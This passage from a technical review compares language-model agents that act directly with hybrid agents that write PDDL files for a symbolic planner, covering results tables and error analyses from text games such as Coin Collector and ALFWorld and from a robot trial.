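(:goal (at driveway))
```

The planner returned a valid plan to open the south door and move south, but the game replied that there was no door to open. The model then added a `no-door` predicate to the domain file, recorded that no door separated the backyard from the driveway, and called the planner again. The new plan was to move south, and it worked. The driveway was a dead end, but two steps later the agent found the coin in a supermarket.

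### The 2025 results

Gong and colleagues compared PDDLego+ with a ReAct-like pure agent that gets up to five retries when the game rejects an action. They also ran a version of PDDLego in which the model writes both files and the game ends at the first error. This setup is harder than the original PDDLego's, which included a correct domain file and allowed retries.

| Model and game | Pure agent | PDDLego, no repair | PDDLego+ |
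|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, Coin Collector | 52% | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1, Coin Collector | 94% | 12% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Coin Collector | 55% | 5% | 41% |
| o4-mini, Coin Collector | 70% | 55% | 95% |
| o3-mini, ALFWorld | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1, ALFWorld | 5% | 1% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, ALFWorld | 17% | 4% | 19% |
| o4-mini, ALFWorld | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Each score comes from 100 games, except that o4-mini played 20 of each.

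Gong and colleagues count PDDLego+ as the winner in six of the eight pairings. However, one of the six is a tie, with both agents completing 4 of 20 ALFWorld games using o4-mini, and two more are leads of two games in 100. PDDLego+ won clearly with o3-mini in both of its pairings and with o4-mini on Coin Collector, though the o4-mini sample was small. The largest gap favored the pure agent. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of Coin Collector games by acting directly and 48% by writing PDDL.

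The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of design. GPT-4.1 was good at exploring rooms but bad at fixing PDDL, and it left 47 of its 114 planner errors on Coin Collector unrepaired. O3-mini had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. With the best model for each design, the pure agent scored 94% and the hybrid scored 86%, or 95% if a result from only 20 games is trusted. On ALFWorld, the hybrid's best score was about twice the pure agent's, though both were low.

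The effect of the repair loops is much clearer. Adding them raised the Coin Collector score by 36 or 37 points for each of the three models that played 100 games.

Gong and colleagues also describe PDDLego+ as robust to complexity, because o3-mini's success rate stayed between 85% and 90% as the number of rooms rose from 3 to 11. But in their tables, the other models' success rates fell with the same hybrid. GPT-4.1 dropped from 70% with 3 rooms to 30% with 11, and DeepSeek-R1 from 55% to 30%.

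### Mistakes in the files

In one ALFWorld game, the task was to clean some lettuce and put it on the countertop. The agent had not seen any lettuce. The model was told to include only what it had observed, but it wrote `(in lettuce cabinet27)`, along with a rule that let the agent clean things in any piece of furniture. The planner then sent the agent to cabinet 27, where it opened the door, saw nothing, and tried to clean the lettuce.

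Gong and colleagues examined 27 unrepaired errors from o3-mini's failed ALFWorld games. About a third were slips of syntax or typing. Another third were wrong action rules, such as a rule for putting an object down that didn't require the agent to be holding it. The rest, which they call the dominant group, were false or useless contents in the problem file:

- The model invented objects or their locations, as with the lettuce.
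- It set goals that were impossible or already met, such as finding an object that the agent was holding.
- It forgot things. A room that the agent had visited would drop out of the file, and the agent would discover it again, sometimes repeatedly until the game ended.

The model forgets because it rewrites the whole problem file at every step. *PDDLEGO* had already tested a remedy in which the model writes only the lines to add, replace or delete, and an ordinary program applies the changes. With GPT-4 Turbo, this raised the Coin Collector score from 58% to 78%.

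On ALFWorld, o3-mini eventually fixed 90% of its planner errors and 74% of its execution errors, but it succeeded in only 38% of games. An average game produced about three planner errors and 1.5 execution errors, and a single unrepaired error ends the game. If errors were independent, o3-mini would fix every error in only about half of its games, which is not far above its actual success rate.

Wrong rules can also survive in games that succeed. Gong and colleagues took ten domain files from games that o3-mini had won on Coin Collector and reused them in new games. Only three were complete. Five left the starting room out of the rule for opening a door, and two left closed doors out of the rule for moving. The complete files led to success in 20 of 30 new games and the flawed ones in 28 of 70. A successful plan is therefore weak evidence that the domain file is right, since the plan may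 never have touched the faulty part. (Other systems repair action rules more systematically, which is a separate problem from finding missing facts.)

### What the scores depend on

PDDLego+'s detailed prompt supplied goal templates and a list of hints, such as that the agent should heat an object at the microwave without putting it inside. With a simpler prompt, o3-mini's score fell from 86% to 68% on Coin Collector and from 38% to 7% on ALFWorld, about the same as the pure agent's score there. The pure agent's prompt contained only some of this advice, so it is hard to say how much of PDDLego+'s 33-point lead on ALFWorld came from the planner.

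The two systems also differ in the reset, which Gong and colleagues describe only for PDDLego+. Their pure agent issues one action at a time, and a rejected action leaves the game unchanged, so it would have had little to undo. The reset may still favour the hybrid because the model keeps what the undone actions revealed. After the lettuce failure, the program undid the step of opening cabinet 27, but the record passed to the model still showed that the cabinet was empty. A real robot would have to spend time opening the cabinet, and it couldn't undo a spilled drink.

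Gong and colleagues also hand-wrote the informative error messages that the outer loop needs, such as one explaining that slicing requires a knife. A later test suggests that this dependence may be only a modest limitation. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *MemPlan*, ran PDDLego+ on 134 ALFWorld games. It completed 94.8% with its detailed messages and 92.5% with the game's standard ones, a difference of three games.

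### Four ways to handle an unknown map

The lettuce game shows that a system designed to plan only from observations may assume things anyway. Huang and colleagues made this choice the subject of their October 2026 study. They call it commitment, meaning how far a plan relies on facts that the agent has not observed. A pure agent and a formalizer can each be cautious or assuming, which gives four agents:

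- The cautious pure agent plans only with connections it has seen. It walks into a new room, reads what is there, and extends its plan.
- The assuming pure agent fills in the missing map for itself and writes a complete plan to the coin. It writes another when the game rejects a move.
- The cautious formalizer works much like PDDLego+, adding to its PDDL files as it explores.
- The assuming formalizer writes its assumptions into the problem file as facts, so the planner returns a complete route.

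Suppose an agent is in room 4 and knows that the coin is in room 7. An agent that assumes missing facts might guess that room 7 is directly east of room 4 and plan to walk east and take the coin. An agent that plans only from observed facts first has to find out what is east of room 4.

All four agents played the same 100 Coin Collector problems with three models, DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Agents had between 9 and 12 attempts, each ending when the agent reached the goal or the game rejected an action. A cautious agent could call the model several times within one attempt because it extended its plan after every success. Formalizers could also revise faulty PDDL up to three times.

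In some runs, the assuming agents received ten priors, which are statements about how likely an unobserved fact is. One was that, 83% of the time, room 3 is directly west of room 8. The cautious agents never received priors, because using one to choose a direction would already be a form of commitment.

| Agent | DeepSeek-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
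| Cautious pure agent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Assuming pure agent | 99% | 99% | 100% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Assuming pure agent with priors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Cautious formalizer | 99% | 100% | 76% | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| Assuming formalizer | 99% | 100% | 75% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Assuming formalizer with priors | 97% | 99% | 73% | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The percentages are problems solved with all connections hidden, and the last two columns are averages per problem across the three models.

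Assuming unobserved facts made almost no difference to how many problems an agent solved, but it changed the number of model calls and failed attempts. Without priors, the assuming pure agent made about 0.6 fewer model calls per problem than the cautious one, but about 2.8 more failed attempts. It therefore comes out ahead only if a failed attempt matters less than about a fifth as much as a model call. With priors, it made 1.8 fewer calls and 1.5 more failed attempts, so it comes out ahead even if a failed attempt matters slightly more than a call. Part of that saving comes from the priors themselves, which the cautious agent didn't have.

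Huang and colleagues recommend that an agent assume missing facts when it has good priors and mistakes are easy to undo, such as clicking the wrong link on a familiar website. They recommend caution when mistakes have serious consequences, as in a laboratory procedure.

Formalizers solved no more problems than pure agents, failed about as often or more often, and made more calls. They also wrote far more text, with the cautious formalizer producing around 30 times as many output tokens as the cautious pure agent (not counting hidden reasoning).

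However, the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of planning ability, because a short search program with no language model also solved all 100 problems. Huang and colleagues wrote the program, which always walks to the nearest known unvisited room.

### Longer routes

Both costs grew with the distance to the coin. For the pure agents without priors, the averages across the three models were:

| Shortest route to the coin | Problems | Cautious: model calls | Assuming: model calls | Assuming: failed attempts |
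|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 42 | 3.14 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| 3 moves | 30 | 4.33 | 3.76 | 2.78 |
| 4 moves | 13 | 5.82 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 5–6 moves | 15 | 6.62 | 5.24 | 4.24 |

The cautious agent averaged fewer than 0.1 failed attempts at every route length. It needs more calls on longer routes because it has to look at each room along the way. The assuming agent fails more on longer routes because its plans rely on more guesses. If each assumed connection is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a two-move plan works 64% of the time and a five-move plan 33%.

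Even so, assuming the missing facts saved more calls per added failed attempt on long routes. On the shortest routes, it saved 0.2 calls and added 1.9 failed attempts, while on the longest it saved 1.4 calls and added 4.2 failed attempts. Priors cut the pure agent's calls further at every length. They saved formalizers few calls on four-move routes, though there were only 13 such problems.

### Why the formalizers failed

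Huang and colleagues sorted each formalizer's failed attempts by cause. The average numbers per problem, without priors, were:

| Formalizer | Unusable PDDL | Wrong position of the agent | Contradicted a known connection | Relied on an unseen connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash, cautious | 0.06 | 1.52 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, cautious | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, cautious | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
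| DeepSeek-Flash, assuming | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 2.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, assuming | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 2.38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, assuming | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 1.67 |

The last column covers failures that result from the risk an assuming agent takes on purpose. Most of the assuming formalizers' failures are of this kind. The other columns cover plain mistakes, some of which are unrelated to missing information.

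DeepSeek-Flash as a cautious formalizer nearly always failed because, after the agent had moved, it copied the old starting room into the new problem file. The planner then found a route from a room the agent had already left. The model introduced this outdated fact even though it had a full record of the agent's moves.

Because of the same mistake, this agent solved only 69% of problems with the whole map in its prompt, compared with 99% when the map was hidden. It had a single attempt when it could see the map, so one stale location ended the game. Hiding the map came with extra attempts, which let the agent recover.

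Qwen3.8-27B instead had trouble writing PDDL. It needed about one revision per problem, and for a quarter of the problems it never produced a usable file. As a formalizer, it scored around 75% whether it used only observed facts or assumed the rest, but it solved every problem when it acted directly.

### Treating likely facts as certain

Priors reduced bad guesses by 42% to 46% among the formalizers that assumed missing facts. With priors available, all three models took a larger share of the unobserved connections in their problem files from the priors, and relied much more on the high-probability ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models over-rely on priors and treat them nearly as facts.

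Some of this is unavoidable because ordinary PDDL cannot state that a connection exists 83% of the time. The model has to either include the connection or leave it out. If it must commit to one map, it should include the likely connections and omit the unlikely ones, so favoring likely connections is not a mistake in itself.

A better sign of over-reliance is that, with priors, Gemini-3-Flash's failures from contradicting a known connection rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. Direct observation of a house should outweigh even reliable statistics about houses in general, but in some of these cases the model wrote a likely connection back into the file after the agent had observed that it wasn't there.

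All the priors in the study were accurate because Huang and colleagues calculated them from the same 100 problems. They did not test wrong or outdated priors, which would probably make an assuming formalizer perform significantly worse, though the size of the effect is unknown.

### Mixing caution and assumption

In one of the two mixtures Huang and colleagues tried, the agent starts by assuming and becomes cautious after a set number of failed attempts. This worked fairly well for pure agents with priors, which averaged about 1.1 failed attempts and 2.9 calls per problem, half a failed attempt fewer and a third of a call more than when assuming throughout. It helped formalizers less reliably. DeepSeek-Flash had more failed attempts than with either strategy alone, because it lost track of the agent's position even more often.

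In the other mixture, the model decides for itself when to assume. Pure agents with priors behaved almost exactly like assuming agents. Without priors, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B became noticeably more careful, with about 1.1 failed attempts, compared with 2.6 to 3.1 for the assuming agents. This suggests that, without a fixed rule, these models adjust at least roughly to how much they know.

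Song and Hoehndorf's MemPlan puts the assumption inside the plan. Suppose the agent needs a mug that it hasn't seen. MemPlan places the mug in an imaginary location and gives the planner a special action that means "assume the mug is here". The planner can use this action for any place the agent hasn't searched, at a cost of

$$\kappa = 1 + 10 \cdot \max(0,\ 0.5 - s),$$

where $s$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how relevant the place seems to the goal. A place with a score of 0.2 costs 4, while any place with a score above 0.5 costs 1, the same as a physical step. The planner therefore tends to try promising places first. Like LLM-DP, MemPlan plans again after every action and rules out places where a search has failed.

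On seven tasks from TextWorld, a family of text games, MemPlan still achieved a perfect score when it weighted all places equally, but its average number of steps rose from 31 to 38. When Song and Hoehndorf removed the record of failed searches, the score fell to 0.64. As with LLM-DP's random guesses, good guesses saved steps, but completing the tasks depended on remembering failed ones. However, if the program misreads one observation, it can rule out the right place for the rest of the game.

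### Where caution didn't help

In ALFWorld, caution did not protect formalizers. Huang and colleagues' five-room version has 15 pieces of furniture and 15 objects, and every task is to move an object to a place in another room. Agents had 20 attempts and were given no priors, because the rooms' contents already followed common sense.

| Agent | DeepSeek-Flash: solved / failed attempts / calls | Qwen3.8-27B: solved / failed attempts / calls |
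|---|---|---|
| Cautious pure agent | 100% / 1.3 / 5.7 | 100% / 0.1 / 5.9 |
| Assuming pure agent | 98% / 2.8 / 3.8 | 100% / 2.7 / 3.7 |
| Cautious formalizer | 63% / 11.6 / 24.4 | 30% / 5.3 / 18.3 |
| Assuming formalizer | 75% / 10.7 / 12.3 | 26% / 3.1 / 6.2 |

In ALFWorld, cautious formalizers made more failed attempts than assuming ones with both models, the opposite of the pattern everywhere else. In a ten-problem trial with Gemini-3-Flash, the cautious formalizer failed slightly less often but still made more than twice as many calls. Huang and colleagues attribute the many formalizer failures to the difficulty of the domain. Caution probably made things worse because a cautious formalizer has to update its PDDL after every short plan. ALFWorld has ten action types, compared with two in Coin Collector, so each update gives the model many more chances to get a rule or a location wrong.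 An assuming formalizer calls the model at most half as often.

Counting failed attempts can also make a weak agent look safe, because an agent that stops early has fewer chances to fail. The assuming formalizer with Qwen3.8-27B averaged 3.1 failed attempts, close to the pure agent's 2.7, but it solved only 26% of the problems. It used an average of 3.3 of its 20 attempts, probably because many runs ended when the model couldn't produce usable PDDL.

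### From 2025 to 2026

The Coin Collector results appear to reverse between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, the hybrid with o3-mini beat the pure agent by 86% to 52%. In 2026, pure agents solved 99% or 100% of the problems with all three models, and formalizers matched them except with Qwen3.8-27B, where they scored about 25 points lower.

The models have certainly improved, but the two tests also differ:

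| | Gong and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the coin | Unknown | Given |
| Number of rooms | 3 to 11 | 9 |
| Doors | Some closed | None |
| After a rejected action | PDDLego+ undoes the plan and gets up to 5 repairs | The agent continues from where it is, with 9 to 12 attempts in all |

Most of these changes make the game easier. Removing the doors should help formalizers in particular, because a rule about doors went wrong in the o3-mini game. Formalizers still did not outperform pure agents in the easier version, which is weak evidence against them. But the 2026 scores do not show how a new pure agent would do on the 2025 game, or how much of the rise from 52% to nearly 100% came from better models.

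Pure agents were already good at this in 2024. In the tests in *PDDLEGO*, which had 11 rooms, doors and a hidden coin, GPT-4 Turbo solved 94% of games by acting directly, while the best version of PDDLego solved 78%. GPT-4.1 also reached 94% a year later. The hybrid's 2025 lead on Coin Collector came from tests with o3-mini and o4-mini, which were unusually poor at acting directly in that setup.

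PDDLego did take fewer steps in the Coin Collector games it won in 2024, averaging 7.8 compared with 13.6 for the pure agent in the games that agent won. It also made far fewer invalid moves. PDDLego did much better in Cooking World, where the agent has to gather ingredients and prepare them according to a recipe, and a wrong step, such as frying something that should be grilled, ruins the meal for good. With GPT-4 Turbo, PDDLego completed 98% of the easy games and the pure agent completed 4%. But PDDLego had a hand-written domain file with the correct cooking rules and a program that automatically picked up ingredients once it had found them, while the pure agent had a description of the rules in English.

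In Song and Hoehndorf's 2026 test, a pure agent also outperformed PDDLego+ on the standard ALFWorld games. ReAct with GPT-5.1 completed 98.5% of the games in an average of 10.9 steps, while PDDLego+ with detailed error messages completed 94.8% in an average of 14.3. PDDLego+ had completed only 38% in its original test, but those games included slicing tasks, which were especially hard, and a different step limit may also explain part of the increase.

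MemPlan completed all 134 games in 6.9 steps on average. Unlike PDDLego+, it starts with the correct domain file that comes with ALFWorld, so it can't get an action rule wrong. In Robotouille, a cooking game, it also beat ReAct with GPT-5.1 by 71% to 64% when actions took effect immediately, and by 41% to 25% when some actions, such as cooking, took time. So a planner still seems useful when it has correct rules and the task is hard enough.

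Correct rules also help a pure agent. In the same ALFWorld test, GPT-4o completed 21% of the games without them and 86% when Song and Hoehndorf added a description of the domain to its prompt.

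## Letting the language model act and the planner check it

In PDDLego+ and MemPlan, the planner chooses every action, so the agent can do only what its PDDL files provide for. Other hybrids let the language model choose the actions and use a program to check them. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) presents SCLPlan (Symbolically Constrained Language Planner), which combines this check with a planner that keeps trying to solve the whole task.

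### How SCLPlan works

A human expert writes the domain file. The system then repeats four steps:

1. The language model reads the task and the list of predicates and writes a goal in PDDL. A program combines the goal with the current record of the world to make a problem file.
2. A symbolic planner searches for a plan that reaches the goal. If it finds one, the agent carries it out, and if every action succeeds, the task counts as complete.
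3. If there is no plan, or an action fails, a ReAct agent reads the task, the state of the world, the history so far and a description of the failure. It then proposes one action.
4. The planner checks the preconditions of that action, and repairs the situation if they don't hold. The agent takes the action and the loop starts again with an updated record.

The check is itself a small planning problem. Suppose the kitchen robot is standing at the left cabinet with the mug in its hand, and the language model proposes putting the mug inside. The program takes the preconditions of `put` and gives them to the planner as a goal:

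```
(:goal (and (at left-cabinet) (holding mug)
            (opened left-cabinet)))
```

If all three conditions already hold, the planner returns an empty plan and the robot puts the mug away. If the cabinet is shut, the planner returns `(open left-cabinet)`, and the robot opens the cabinet first. If no plan can make the conditions true, the model receives a description of the failure and must propose a different action.

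### A bag that is out of sight

Byrd and colleagues also ran SCLPlan on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. One task was to place a blue bag next to a traffic cone. The robot couldn't see a bag, but the instruction mentioned that a person nearby might know about it. When asked, the person offered to provide the bag in return for a drink.

Assuming that the robot has to be close to a person to speak and close to an object to pick it up, SCLPlan would handle the task roughly like this:

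1. The model writes the goal that the bag is beside the cone. The robot's record contains no bag, so the planner finds no plan.
2. The ReAct agent proposes speaking to the person. The robot is too far away, so the check adds a move. The robot walks over and asks about the bag.
3. The person asks for a drink. The domain file has no rules about bargains, so the planner still can't help. The ReAct agent proposes picking up a can, the check adds the walk to the can, and the agent then takes it to the person.
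4. The bag comes into view and the program adds it to the record. The planner now finds a complete plan, which is to go to the bag, pick it up, go to the cone and drop it. It takes over and finishes the task.

A symbolic planner alone failed this task, but ReAct completed it both with and without the check. The symbolic parts were therefore not needed to complete the robot task that most clearly involved a missing object.

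### What the check and the planner each added

| | ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini | ALFWorld, GPT-4o | Harder tasks, GPT-4o-mini | Harder tasks, GPT-4o | Robot, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 35.1% | 61.9% | 1 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 5 of 10 |
| ReAct with the check | 81.3% | 97.0% | 11 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 7 of 10 |
| SCLPlan | 99.3% | 98.5% | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 10 of 10 |

On the 134 ALFWorld games, the check accounts for most of the improvement. About a quarter of the ReAct agent's proposed actions had unmet preconditions, and the check repaired 53% of these with GPT-4o-mini and 70% with GPT-4o. Adding the planner then gained 18 points with GPT-4o-mini but only two games with GPT-4o. In the full system, the planner chose about four-fifths of the actions.

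It is unclear how much information was missing in these games. In a separate test on ten of them, ReAct with GPT-4o-mini used about 33,900 tokens over 24 steps, or 1,400 per step. SCLPlan used 1,700 tokens for an entire game, so it can't have called the language model often and had room for only a short search. Byrd and colleagues took the state of the world from the simulator's data. If this included objects that the agent had not found yet, the ALFWorld scores are weak evidence of how well SCLPlan handles missing facts. But Byrd and colleagues also describe a list of objects that grows as the agent discovers them.

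The 16 harder tasks run in AI2-THOR, the household simulator behind ALFWorld, and include "Cook an egg" and "Rinse off the pan". Byrd and colleagues removed the actions for heating, cooling and cleaning, so the agent has to work out that it can rinse a pan by putting it in the sink and turning on the water.

On these tasks, the planner found a complete plan in only 0.4% of attempts with GPT-4o-mini and 1.6% with GPT-4o. (These can't be percentages of tasks, because one task in 16 is already 6%.) The domain file probably lacked rules connecting running water to a clean pan, so the planner could not reach the goal. The planner chose 2% of the actions with GPT-4o-mini and 6% with GPT-4o, while the check supplied 35% and 29%, so nearly all the symbolic work was checking and repair.

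With GPT-4o-mini, the full system completed one fewer task than the version with only the check. That difference could easily be chance, but letting the planner take over adds a way to fail. SCLPlan treats a task as complete once a plan reaches the goal that the language model wrote, even if that goal is wrong.

### Why a check needs less information

The planner needs one rule and the robot's position to check `open`, but planning the whole mug task requires the mug's location, the state of the cabinet, and the rules for all the actions along the way. Suppose each required fact has an independent 0.9 probability of being in the record. The record would then contain both facts for a two-fact check 81% of the time, and all the facts for a twelve-fact plan 28% of the time.

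The real difference is probably larger, because the next action mostly depends on nearby things the robot can see. Checking works particularly well for searches, because going to a cabinet and opening it have few preconditions, none of which involves the mug.

Checking an action also doesn't require information about why the action is useful. In the egg example, the check requires the conditions for turning on a stove, such as the agent being next to it. The language model supplies the knowledge that a hot stove cooks eggs, which a full planner would need as a written rule.

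Repairs need more information than checks, because a repair is a short plan. If the model proposes taking a mug that nobody has located, the check can block the action, but the planner can't find a way to make it possible. Checking several steps in advance is also more demanding, because a later step may depend on a guess about a cupboard that the robot hasn't opened yet. In *GAVEL* (2026), for example, the language model writes a whole sequence of actions, and a program tests it against a graph of where things are believed to be. The program repairs the violations it can and returns the rest to the model.

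A basic checker can be small. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses one written in about 250 lines of Python, with no PDDL domain file and no planner. It tracks where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, and which objects are open, switched on or placed on something. When an action breaks a rule, the language model receives the reason and rewrites that part of the plan.

### When the program doesn't know

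When the record doesn't show whether a precondition holds, the closed-world assumption treats it as false, so the check blocks the action even if it would have been fine. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead marks each condition as true, false or unknown, and blocks an action if a condition is false but not if it is unknown. Using GPT-5.6 Luna and no symbolic planner, the system completed 132 of the 134 ALFWorld games.

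OntoAct is stricter about actions that could waste effort. In a simulated factory with a hidden fault, the agent can inspect machines freely, but it can make a repair that depends on a diagnosis only after its observations support that diagnosis. This is sensible because inspecting a machine costs much less than replacing the wrong one. In medium-sized factories, OntoAct fixed 83% of the faults and made an average of 2.4 useless repairs per case. A ReAct agent that could look up the same maintenance records fixed 53% and averaged 13.4 useless repairs.

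Symbolic rules that block useful actions can make an agent perform worse than the language model alone, although Byrd and colleagues argue that an agent with symbolic parts will at worst match it. Lee and colleagues also tested NeSyC, a system that learns its own rules, in a survival game with altered mechanics. The conditions it learned were so strict that they blocked its planning, and the agent repeatedly just waited. It scored 0.9% on average, compared with 8.0% for ReAct, which had no such rules.

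### Permitted actions that don't help

A precondition check tests whether the agent can take an action, not whether the action serves the user's goal. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) gives the example of a plan that puts a candle in a closed gift basket without opening it. The simulated goal may count as partly met, even though the plan couldn't be carried out. The check catches this mistake, but it can't catch a plan whose actions are all possible and lead to the wrong result.

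Checking that each action is permitted does not catch every mistake. One ReAct agent, told to put a cooked potato slice in the fridge, sliced the potato and put it in the fridge raw, and every action it took was permitted. An agent is also permitted to keep returning to a cabinet it has already searched. Repairs can also help the agent carry out a mistake. If the user wants the mug in the left-hand cabinet and the model chooses the right-hand one, SCLPlan will open the right-hand cabinet for it.

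Bui and colleagues measured this limit on 305 tasks from an outside benchmark, which scored the plans with its own program. Their checker raised the share of executable plans by 3.6 and 3.7 percentage points for two small models and lowered it by 1.5 points for a larger one, but the plans were no more correct. In a simulator, adding the checker raised the share of successful steps by 11 points when the model wrote its plan in one go. The gain was only 4 points, and not statistically significant, when the model first divided the task into subgoals.

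Pure agents can also complete more tasks even when more of their actions are rejected. *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026) tested several of them on ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. When GPT-4o acted without writing any reasoning, it completed 54% of the tasks, and the game rejected 21% of its actions. An agent using the paper's own method completed 64% of the tasks, though the game rejected 28% of its actions.

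### Repeated runs and the robot

Byrd and colleagues also ran each of ten ALFWorld games ten times to see how much the outcome varied. For each game they calculated the standard deviation of success, and then averaged over the games:

| Model | ReAct: success (deviation) | With the check | SCLPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.03 (0.05) | 0.15 (0.16) | 0.32 (0.32) |
| Llama 8B | 0.07 (0.09) | 0.32 (0.22) | 0.77 (0.39) |
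| Llama 70B | 0.36 (0.24) | 0.71 (0.19) | 0.89 (0.13) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.43 (0.39) | 0.78 (0.23) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 (0.31) | 0.94 (0.10) | 1.00 (0.00) |

With SCLPlan, the stronger models became more consistent and the two weakest became less so. But ReAct with Llama 3B was consistent mainly because it nearly always failed. If an agent completes a game with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the outcome is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and highest when $p$ is 0.5. Raising a very low success rate towards 0.5 therefore tends to make an agent less consistent, but most users would still prefer the agent that succeeds more often.

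The results from the real robot are harder to interpret. With the check, the robot completed five tasks that it had failed with ReAct alone, but it failed three that it had completed with ReAct alone, including putting a blue bag in a red container. Each system attempted each task only about once, so these differences may be due to chance.

The symbolic planner alone completed three of the ten robot tasks. It probably failed some of the others because a PDDL goal describes only the desired final state. The task "Pick up and set down both objects" may leave everything where it started, so a planner given only the final state would have nothing to do.

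### How strong was the ReAct baseline?

The ReAct agent in these tests probably didn't know all the action rules. It received the name, arguments and a plain-language description of each action, along with the state of the world and the history. The planner used a domain file that contained the preconditions and effects. Byrd and colleagues don't print the descriptions, which may have mentioned some of the preconditions. The check therefore added a reliable way of applying the rules and at least some of the rules themselves. Song and Hoehndorf's ALFWorld test showed how much a description of the domain can help a pure agent.

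ReAct also had no worked examples. Byrd and colleagues left them out to avoid tuning the prompt, and because examples could give away the answers. This is reasonable, but it lowers the baseline a lot. Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, gave ReAct one example. They also tested a variant, ReflAct, in which the model describes its current situation in relation to the goal before each action. Jung and Jung's SGG-ReflAct adds a list of four subgoals, which the language model writes at the start, and has the agent reflect on the current one. All these agents played the same number of ALFWorld games, and none used a symbolic planner:

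| Agent | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct without examples, Byrd and colleagues | 35.1% | 61.9% |
| ReAct with an example, Jung and Jung | 45.5% | 80.6% |
| ReAct with an example, Kim and colleagues | 53.0% | 85.1% |
| ReflAct, Kim and colleagues | 66.4% | 93.3% |
| SGG-ReflAct, Jung and Jung | 72.4% | 90.3% |

With GPT-4o, the best of these agents comes within 4 points of ReAct with the check and about 5 points of SCLPlan. With GPT-4o-mini, the best is 9 points behind ReAct with the check and 27 points behind SCLPlan. So the weak baseline explains most of SCLPlan's lead with GPT-4o, but much less of it with GPT-4o-mini.

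In one ReflAct game, the agent picked up lettuce and tried to cool it while standing at the countertop. The game returned "Nothing happens". The model then inferred that it had to be at the fridge, went there and cooled the lettuce. A precondition check would have prevented one wasted action, which matters little in a game but could matter more on a real robot.

*ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improves on ReAct by letting an agent split its task into subgoals and pass each one to a new agent, which sees only the history of its own subgoal. The new agents can run in order, or each can start only if the previous one fails. For example, a second agent may search the bedroom if the first finds nothing in the kitchen. The agents share a record of where they have seen objects, and each receives examples from similar subgoals in earlier runs.

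On 100 household tasks that often involved several rooms, ReAcTree with Qwen 2.5 72B completed 61%, compared with 31% for a ReAct agent with the same kinds of memory. Without the shared record and the matched examples, the scores were 31% and 13%. The gains were smaller on ALFRED, a set of shorter tasks in single rooms. ReAcTree also takes longer. With Llama 3.1 70B, it averaged 199 seconds on tasks that ReAct finished in 109.

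Choi and colleagues show that an agent can double ReAct's score without a symbolic planner, so a large lead over ReAct is weak evidence that an agent needs a planner. They didn't test a hybrid, so their results can't show that ReAcTree would match SCLPlan.

Of ReAcTree's 39 failures, 13 were failed searches, 12 were execution errors such as confusing two objects, 10 came from vague instructions such as "give me 2 drinks", and 4 came from bad subgoals. A precondition check would probably have prevented few of these failures. The agents chose each action from a list of skills available at that moment, and this list may already have ruled out some impossible actions.

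## When the planner's description of the world is wrong or incomplete

A checker can only enforce the rules it has, and most of the hybrids described so far started with correct ones. An agent that doesn't know where a mug is can look for it, but it has to infer a missing action rule from failed actions, records of earlier actions, or general knowledge.

### Heating the mug

Suppose the kitchen also has a microwave, which is shut, and the robot has to heat the mug. The correct rule is:

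```
(:action heat
  :parameters (?i - item ?m - microwave)
  :precondition (and (at ?m) (in ?i ?m) (not (opened ?m)))
  :effect (hot ?i))
```

A microwave also counts as a place, so the robot can go to it, open it and put things in it. If the author forgets `(not (opened ?m))`, the condition that the door is shut, the planner returns a plan of six actions that ends like this:

```
(open microwave)
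(put mug microwave)
(heat mug microwave)
```

The microwave doesn't start because its door is open. Every fact in the problem file was true, so checking the kitchen more carefully would not have prevented the failure.

If the author writes the `heat` rule correctly, so that it requires the microwave door to be closed, the planner finds no plan, even though the task is easy in the real kitchen. The domain file has rules for `go`, `open`, `take` and `put` but not for `close`, so once the robot has opened the microwave, no action can shut it.

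The domain file can also lack a predicate it needs. If it has no predicate for whether the microwave is plugged in, no rule can include that condition. Someone has to add the predicate and give the robot a way to tell when it is true.

### Which rule is wrong?

A failed action doesn't show what is wrong with its rule. When `heat` fails, any of four missing preconditions could explain it, because none of them was true at the time: the door is shut, the robot is holding the mug, its hand isn't empty, or the mug is already hot. Anyone who has used a microwave can pick the right one, though logic alone isn't enough to do so.

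Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, measured how much this kind of knowledge helps. They used 12 planning domains in which earlier researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. A symbolic program searched for the smallest set of changes that passed a set of tests, which consisted of plans that should work and plans that should fail at a given step. It passed every test by design, but it often changed the wrong thing. Its F1 score was 0.49. (F1 combines the share of proposed changes that are right with the share of needed changes that the program finds, and 1 is perfect.)

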